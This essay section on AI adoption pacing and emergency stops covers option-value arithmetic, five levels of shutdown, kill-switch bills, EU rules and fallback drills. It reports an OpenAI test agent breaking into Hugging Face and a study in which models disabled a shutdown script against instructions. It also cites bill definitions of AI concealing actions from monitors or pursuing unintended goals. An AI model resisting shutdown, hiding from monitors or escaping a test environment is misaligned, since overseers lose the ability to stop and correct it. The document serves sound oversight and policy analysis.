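The evidence for this is mixed. To explain why safety slows adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals were already using it when researchers discovered how badly it performed. The Australian government also expanded Robodebt despite legal warnings. Organisations may therefore skip the cautious stages when they expect to save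 money and the errors harm other people.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions. Their analysis excludes military AI, which rules out uses such as Claude in the US Defense Department. They also describe social media as a case where competition encouraged companies to neglect safety, and where regulators were slow to act. Social harms are harder to trace to one product than car crashes are, so companies suffer less for causing them.

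*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) answers critics who point to the rapid growth of chatbots by distinguishing access to a system from serious use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. In an American survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

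This resembles the distinction between reach and integration, and it limits what slow adoption can achieve. Slow changes in working habits give people time to prevent dependence, but they do not protect against a fault that reaches everyone with the next update, as happened in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that new abilities now reach users immediately, whereas in the 1990s the price of computers and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet. They also note that GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to reason at length, greatly increased the use of reasoning models. A host can therefore change how people use a system without waiting for their habits to change.

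Some organisations also change their habits quickly. The software company that He and colleagues studied attributed about 90% of its code changes to AI within a year of setting its target. This does not refute the claim about critical work, because code is easier to correct than a medical decision. But a company can use such code in critical systems.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor write that an attacker can cause harm without going through an organisation's slow adoption process. As in their original essay, they propose stronger defences throughout society against deliberate misuse, rather than relying on slow adoption to prevent it. These defences include better security testing for hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

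### The value of waiting

Economists have studied how quickly to adopt something whose harm may be permanent. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area whose value is uncertain. If development is irreversible and people will learn more later, leaving the area alone has an extra benefit because it preserves the choice. This benefit, now usually called *option value*, exists even for a planner who is not averse to risk.

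Suppose a health service considers an AI system for deciding how urgently patients need treatment. The system would bring benefits worth €10 million a year for two years. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would cause no harm in the first year but €60 million of harm in the second. By then, the health service could no longer do without it. If other countries' experience will reveal any flaw before the second year, the expected values in millions of euros are

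adopt now = 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6

wait a year, then adopt only if there is no flaw = 0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting is better than adopting now, even though adopting now has a positive value. If the health service could abandon the system as soon as it learned of a flaw, adopting now would be worth 10 + 8 = 18 and would easily be the best choice. The case for waiting therefore depends on how hard the system is to remove, and an organisation that makes removal easier can justify adopting sooner.

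Waiting also means losing the first year's benefit of €10 million. In the colonoscopy trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI helped doctors find at least one adenoma in about eight more patients out of every 100. If that average held in a hospital that does 5,000 examinations a year, doctors would find adenomas in about 400 fewer patients during a year's delay.

A stronger objection is that health services may learn nothing by waiting. If they all wait for each other, none will know more in the second year. Adopting then would have an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the health service would never adopt, and waiting would have a value of 0. Adopting everywhere at once would be better, with an expected value of 6. This is the best economic argument for iterative deployment.

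A trial is better still if it reveals the flaw in time. If the health service used the system in 5% of its hospitals for the first year, it would gain €0.5 million and risk 5% of the harm:

trial, then expand only if there is no flaw = 0.5 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.9

That is nearly as good as learning from other countries' experience. But if the flaw appears only when every hospital uses the system, the trial gives false reassurance, and expanding after it is no better informed than adopting the system everywhere at once.

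Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman extended this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new one may turn out to be capable of causing a disaster, after which some sectors that use it cannot switch back. Society becomes more confident as time passes without a disaster. If μ is the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes a disaster at an average rate of λ per year, then after t quiet years

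probability that it is dangerous = μ × e^(−λt) / (1 − μ + μ × e^(−λt))

With μ at 20% and λ at 0.3, five years without a disaster reduce the probability to about 5%. The best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. If the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity gains, faster growth is a reason for slower adoption, because a disaster would destroy more and society could still collect much of the benefit later. Private firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps, but it is generally not the best policy, because a disaster would do more harm in some sectors than in others.

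The calculation assumes that years without a disaster provide evidence even if few people use the technology. If the chance of disaster instead rises in proportion to use, five years at 1% of full use provide only as much evidence as 18 days at full use, and the probability falls only from 20% to 19.8%. Slow adoption would then limit the damage but leave society almost as uncertain as before. To become more certain, society would have to rely on research or controlled tests, or accept more risk.

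### The host's power

Wide use improves control most when users can see a fault, somebody collects their reports, and one company runs all the copies and can return to an earlier version before people depend on the new one. The company must also be willing to make the change. Facebook had most of these advantages with its "angry" reaction, but took more than a year after confirming the problem to set the reaction's weight to zero. Public pressure can help, as it probably did with GPT-4o, but it works better on faults that embarrass a company than on faults that make its product more popular.

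A host that can correct a model for all its users also has power over them. An update can break a customer's workflow, alter the answers a professional relies on, or favour the host's own interests, and customers may not know what has changed. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Governments can use this power too, as when a government order led Anthropic to close Fable 5 to all users. An attacker who gains control of the host's systems could also reach all its customers.

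Narayanan and Kapoor oppose central control as the main defence against misuse, although their work on slow adoption supports the case for optimism. They accept that the use of a closed model may be easier to monitor. But they warn that many applications built on the same model share its weaknesses, and that restricting who may build or distribute powerful models would concentrate the market further. In their 2026 essay, they add that such restrictions would gain only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up.

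Where the host allows it, customers can regain some control over a hosted model by keeping a fixed version and testing each update before accepting it. This helps protect a hospital from unexpected changes, but it also delays corrections. If the hospital takes three weeks to approve an update, a fault that the host can fix in a day will remain in the hospital's version for three more weeks, unless the host can overrule the hospital in an emergency.

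## Emergency stops, fallbacks and exit plans

One of the broadest emergency stops is for a host to close a model to every customer. People can also cancel a single task, take away an agent's passwords, suspend one customer or, in an extreme case, cut the power to a data centre. A narrow stop interrupts less legitimate work, but whoever uses it has to know where the fault is.

### Five levels of stopping

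The times in this table are rough estimates and assume that somebody has already decided to act.

| What stops | Who can act | How fast | What keeps running | Legitimate work that halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | The agent's user or operator | Seconds | The agent's other tasks, and anything it has already sent out | That task |
| An agent's credentials | The organisation using it, or the owner of the system it connects to | Minutes, sometimes an hour or more | The model, and the agent's access to other systems | All the agent's work in that system |
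| One customer's access | The model's host | Minutes | The service for everyone else | All the customer's work with the model |
| A model for all users | The host | Minutes to a day | Other models and any downloaded copies | Every customer's work with the model |
| A data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Copies of the model in other data centres | Everything else in the building |

In *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an AFP story published by NDTV, University of Toronto computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explains that the organisation that deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power. But server software commonly restarts any program that ends unexpectedly, so an operator who kills the program without cancelling the job may find a new copy running seconds later.

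An agent's *credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that let it into other systems. If the wholesaler revokes its payment agent's access to the bank, the agent can still do most of its useful work, such as matching invoices with orders. But many systems issue temporary tokens that remain valid until they expire, so a revoked agent may be able to act for another hour unless the system checks on every request whether access has been revoked. An administrator also needs a complete list of the agent's credentials, including any it created itself.

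A host can suspend a customer without knowing which of the customer's agents is at fault. If a hospital uses one account for everything, a suspension over one misused research tool would also disable the software that drafts discharge letters. Separate accounts for each use would prevent this.

Closing a model to all users works well only if the host controls everything the model has started. Papernot gives the example of an AI system that spreads a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. People would then have to stop every copy on every device at the same time. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, likewise thinks an emergency shutdown is feasible for a centralised system that its operator controls, but much harder once AI programs can act on other people's software and machines.

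Cutting the power to a data centre may not stop a model, because large hosts run each model in several places and their software moves users to another site when one fails. Unrelated customers in the building may have no such backup and lose service. A power cut is therefore mainly useful when the operator no longer trusts the software that carries out its commands.

The usual advice is to try the narrowest stop first, but that can be a mistake when harm accumulates quickly. Let c be the cost of the narrow stop, C the cost of the wide one, w the chance that the narrow stop works, h the harm per minute, and t the minutes it takes to find out whether it has worked. If the wide stop always works, the expected costs are

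narrow stop first = c + (1 − w) × (h × t + C)

wide stop at once = C

Suppose an agent is deleting a company's customer records. Revoking its credentials costs €5,000 in lost work and has a 70% chance of ending the problem. Switching off all the company's agents costs €500,000. If the deletions cost €10,000 a minute and the company needs ten minutes to see whether they have stopped, revoking the credentials first costs €185,000 on average. If they cost €200,000 a minute, it costs €755,000 on average, so the company should switch off all its agents immediately.

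### The AI Kill Switch Act

Several proposals in 2026 would require developers to be able to stop their models, and some would let a government order them to do so. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is the most detailed. Under the text its sponsor published, the Department of Homeland Security would require the largest providers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, shut the system down, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use.

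The department would also have to consider milder steps for cases with credible evidence of a risk. These include slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to take into account that such steps could themselves disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill's rules would cover a company that offers an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar, if developing the system took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices and the system earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A developer that only publishes weights for download would therefore not be covered.

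The department could order a company to act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
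- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The last category is much broader than the second because it requires no damage. It could cover an agent that ignores an instruction in a power station, even if nothing goes wrong. But the department could not issue an order merely because it expected an incident.

An order would take effect even if the company appealed. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and the request would count as denied if the department did not decide within five days. It could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Meanwhile, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit or inspection. Preserving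 the weights helps investigators and lets the company restore the service if the order turns out to be wrong.

The penalty for defying an order could be $20 million a day. That is about 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its system. A company that earns $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so the penalty alone might not make defiance unprofitable.

This power would be too slow to stop a failure like the one that ruined Knight Capital in 45 minutes. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the department would have to consult the Commerce Department and the head of national intelligence before giving an order. The power is better suited to cases where a company knows about a dangerous fault and refuses to act. For faster failures, the useful part of the bill is its requirement that companies be able to stop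 their own systems.

The AI kill switch bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026 may not cover the incident that preceded it. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the break-in began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill covers systems offered to others, and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ends when an agent escapes. Even then, the bill might not apply, because the model was unreleased.

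On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu hopes to pass it before this Congress ends in early January.

### The Emergency Button Act, California and the United Kingdom

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company would operate the switch and decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, so the Senate has not voted on the bill's merits. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further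 delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that asked a group of experts, among other things, how companies and the state could ensure that dangerous models can be shut down. Their recommendations appeared in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a plan that would require companies to have verified shutdown procedures for their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state would use this power if a company refused to contain a system itself.

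According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of the system to issue an emergency order. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. As with the federal bill, a company would have to obey the order while challenging it, but it could ask a court for a temporary injunction. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order and update its guidance.

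The Californian plan also covers preparation in more depth. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, companies would draw up shutdown procedures with their cloud providers for training runs, autonomous agents and user access. Independent bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, or within 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. The report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

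None of this is law, and California has no such shutdown power. Its legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

The British government rejected an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones to add a kill switch to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, the government argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not prevent people elsewhere from building or misusing them. The first argument is sound for AI as a whole but much weaker for a single hosted model such as Fable 5, which Anthropic closed worldwide. The second shows that a domestic power would not be enough by itself, but a block could still protect British users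 from a model that was harming them, provided they reached it through a service that Britain could restrict.

### When a stop does more harm than the fault

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the proposals leave it unclear who would trigger a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The question of justification can be put as a simple rule. If p is the chance that a suspected fault is real, H is the harm that stopping now would prevent if it is, and C is the harm the interruption would do, people should stop the system when

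p × H > C, or p > C / H

In the wholesaler's case, a day of double payments costs €18,000. If a day without the agent would cost €9,000 in late fees and temporary staff, the finance director should stop it once he is more than 50% sure of the fault. If two clerks could pay the urgent invoices by hand, reducing that cost to €900, he should stop it once he is more than 5% sure. A good fallback therefore makes people safer even before they use it, because they can stop the system on weaker evidence.

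Papernot expects that denying computing power will become harder to use as a kill switch as organisations automate more of their work, because legitimate functions would halt too. Senator Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Switching off a dose calculator may well be more dangerous than leaving it on with a warning. But his objection applies mainly to a mandate that requires the same switch everywhere. The House bill would cover only a few very large providers and would let the department start with milder measures.

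In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a shutdown could disrupt customers' work overnight and do economic damage if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. He also thinks that clear safety requirements would make companies more willing to invest in AI. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu similarly argue that developers able to shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. This seems plausible for a bank choosing an agent, but nobody has shown that a kill-switch law would increase adoption overall.

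Officials could also misuse the power to stop a model. A government might threaten a shutdown because it disliked the company's politics or wanted better contract terms. The House bill's requirement to report each order to Congress would discourage this, as would California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure. But a company that won its appeal after two months would not get back the business it had lost. Attackers who stole the authority to stop a model could cut off every hospital or bank that depends on it. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would reduce this risk but cause some delay.

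The ThoughtSpot executive makes a different objection in TechRadar, that kill switches would not have prevented the incidents that prompted the proposals. Models reached real systems because staff had misconfigured their test environments, and organisations did not know what their agents could reach. The Hugging Face case supports this. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Nobody could have used a kill switch in time without knowing that there was something to stop. But this is an argument for having better monitoring as well as a kill switch, because OpenAI still needed a way to contain the agents once it knew. The ability to revoke credentials quickly is a form of kill switch.

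### Duties under European law

The European Union has enacted its main requirement to build a stop into AI systems, but the requirement does not yet apply. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in running electricity and water networks, to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The safe state matters because an immediate halt is not always safe, as when Waymo cars stopped in the road in San Francisco.

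The organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Legislators postponed these rules in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

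General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, come under separate rules. Article 55, on models with systemic risk, requires continuous risk management but, as the TechRadar article notes, does not mention a red button. However, Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. It is much easier to enforce against a hosted model than against published weights.

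Neither article ensures that customers can work without the model. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, comes closer for financial firms. A bank, insurer or investment firm that buys an outside technology service for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy that lets it leave without disrupting its business, breaching regulations or reducing the quality of its service to clients. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and work, and test and review the plan. These rules can cover a hosted language model that supports such a function, although DORA does not single out AI.

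Exit plans of this kind work when a supplier fails slowly or a contract ends. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves. A government order that shuts down a model the same evening leaves no time for a transition. If a bank needs three months to move to another model, it also needs a way to operate in the meantime, perhaps by using an older model or doing the work by hand.

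### Designing for correction

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity incident response to set out how developers should prepare for a model that proves dangerous after release. Its measures range from blocking particular users or limiting how often people can use the model to removing a capability, prohibiting a type of use and shutting the model down. It recommends that developers keep control over access, maintain a team that can apply these measures, and agree with customers in advance that they may do so.

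That last recommendation is important for integrated systems. A hospital that knows its supplier may disable image analysis at an hour's notice can arrange for a radiologist to be on call. The paper covers only hosted models, on the grounds that most such restrictions are unenforceable once weights are public. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the paper's term in its "graduated deployment-corrections framework" and lists many of the same measures. It also adds moving dependent operations to a backup, which would have helped the wholesaler.

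In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other national agencies published principles for AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advised operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to make sure equipment can keep running safely if the AI fails. They also strongly advised against letting language models make safety decisions. The local safety checks in Google's data centre cooling system are one way to follow this advice.

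The 2026 systems-safety analysis of loss of control implies a stricter rule, that a deployment must not create dependencies that prevent safe shutdown or rollback. Each time an organisation connects new software to a model, it can test this by switching off the model in a copy of the system and checking whether the software carries on with a substitute or fails clearly. Software that silently continues with old or missing data does not pass. At the wholesaler, this test would have shown that the warehouse stopped reordering without the agent's "paid" mark.

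The test covers only connections that somebody has declared. In ITPro, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends an inventory of models, the critical processes that use them, and the data and systems connected to each. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, doubts that people could find every AI system in an emergency, because AI now runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres. Her doubt is another reason to make the inventory in advance.

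### Evidence from drills and outages

ITPro reports that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells security products and so benefits from alarming results, but even its prediction would have meant that most organisations were unprepared.

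There is good evidence that hosts can stop their own models. Anthropic closed Fable 5 and OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, both within about a day, but neither model was trying to prevent it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple tasks on a computer where a script would shut them down partway through. The models could edit the script file, and several sometimes disabled it to finish the work. They did this even when explicitly told not to, in some cases in up to 97% of runs. The experiment provides little evidence about what a model could do to a host's power supply, but it is a strong reason to put a stop outside the reach of the agent it controls.

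Evidence on fallbacks comes mostly from systems without AI. Netflix has for years used a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off its servers at random, so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the servers it rented to customers. Netflix reported that the restarts affected 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers and that 22 did not come back, but that it had no downtime because its software replaced those 22. The servers were interchangeable, but a second language model can have different weaknesses from the first. Switching to it automatically may therefore keep the service running but change its answers.

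Manual fallbacks have also worked in real emergencies. In December 2015, attackers took over control computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff still knew how to use them. Customers of a more automated utility might have been without power for longer.

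Hospitals provide a less encouraging example. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) found 76 reports of patient-safety incidents linked to electronic record outages. In 46% of them, staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow it, and they carried it out successfully in only 28%. Staff have little reason to file an incident report when a procedure works, so these figures do not show how often downtime procedures fail, but they do show that a written procedure is not enough.

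Successful drills are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If a firm tests its stop twice a year for five years and it works all ten times, its failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. This figure comes from the exact calculation behind the rule of three, because the rule's shortcut, 3 divided by the number of tests, is inaccurate for so few tests. Drills are more valuable for the faults they reveal than as proof of reliability. Surprise drills reveal more than announced ones because staff who expect a test tend to prepare for it.

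No organisation appears to have published results from a drill in which it cut off, without warning, a language model used for critical work and measured the effect on that work. There also seem to be no public results from exit tests of AI services under DORA. Regulators may hold such results, but outsiders cannot tell whether the required plans would work.

### A control room with a stop, a fallback and a tested return

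The control room that depends on a model to forecast electricity demand could prepare for all of this at modest cost. Suppose its region uses 2,000 megawatts (MW) on average, and the model's forecasts are typically off by 30 MW and forecasts made by hand by 60 MW.

Every half hour, simple software compares the forecast with actual demand. It raises an alarm if the error exceeds 100 MW twice in a row or if a forecast does not arrive. The shift supervisor may then disconnect the model without asking anyone. The emergency stop is a switch in the scheduling software, out of the model's reach. It makes the software reject new forecasts from the model and mark every schedule based on the last six hours of forecasts, so that operators can check decisions already made, such as when to start a power station.

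As a fallback, an operator forecasts demand by taking the figure from the same weekday a week earlier, adjusting it for temperature with a printed table and entering the result. This takes about 20 minutes. Because this forecast is less accurate, the utility keeps more generating capacity in reserve. If it normally holds a reserve of three times the typical forecast error, the reserve rises from 90 to 180 MW. At €10 per MW per hour, the extra 90 MW costs €900 an hour, or €7,200 for an eight-hour shift.

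This changes how sure the supervisor has to be of a fault before she disconnects the model. If a bad forecast would cost €600,000 over the shift, she should disconnect it when the chance of a real fault exceeds 1.2%. If nobody could make a forecast by hand and a shift without one cost €300,000, she would have to wait until that chance reached 50%.

After engineers correct the fault, the model runs for 48 hours without its forecasts being used in any schedules. The engineers compare its 96 half-hourly forecasts with actual demand and with the forecasts made by hand. Good forecasts in mild weather are weak evidence that a fault that appeared in a heatwave is fixed, so they also test the model on data from the day it failed. A different supervisor then reconnects it during a quiet night, and the next shift keeps making forecasts by hand as a precaution.

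Each of the six two-person teams works one shift by hand every quarter, for a total of 24 shifts a year at an extra cost of €172,800. In some drills, the supervisor does not warn the maintenance planners and other departments that the model will be off. If a planner then reports that a spreadsheet has stopped updating, the utility has found a connection that was missing from its inventory.
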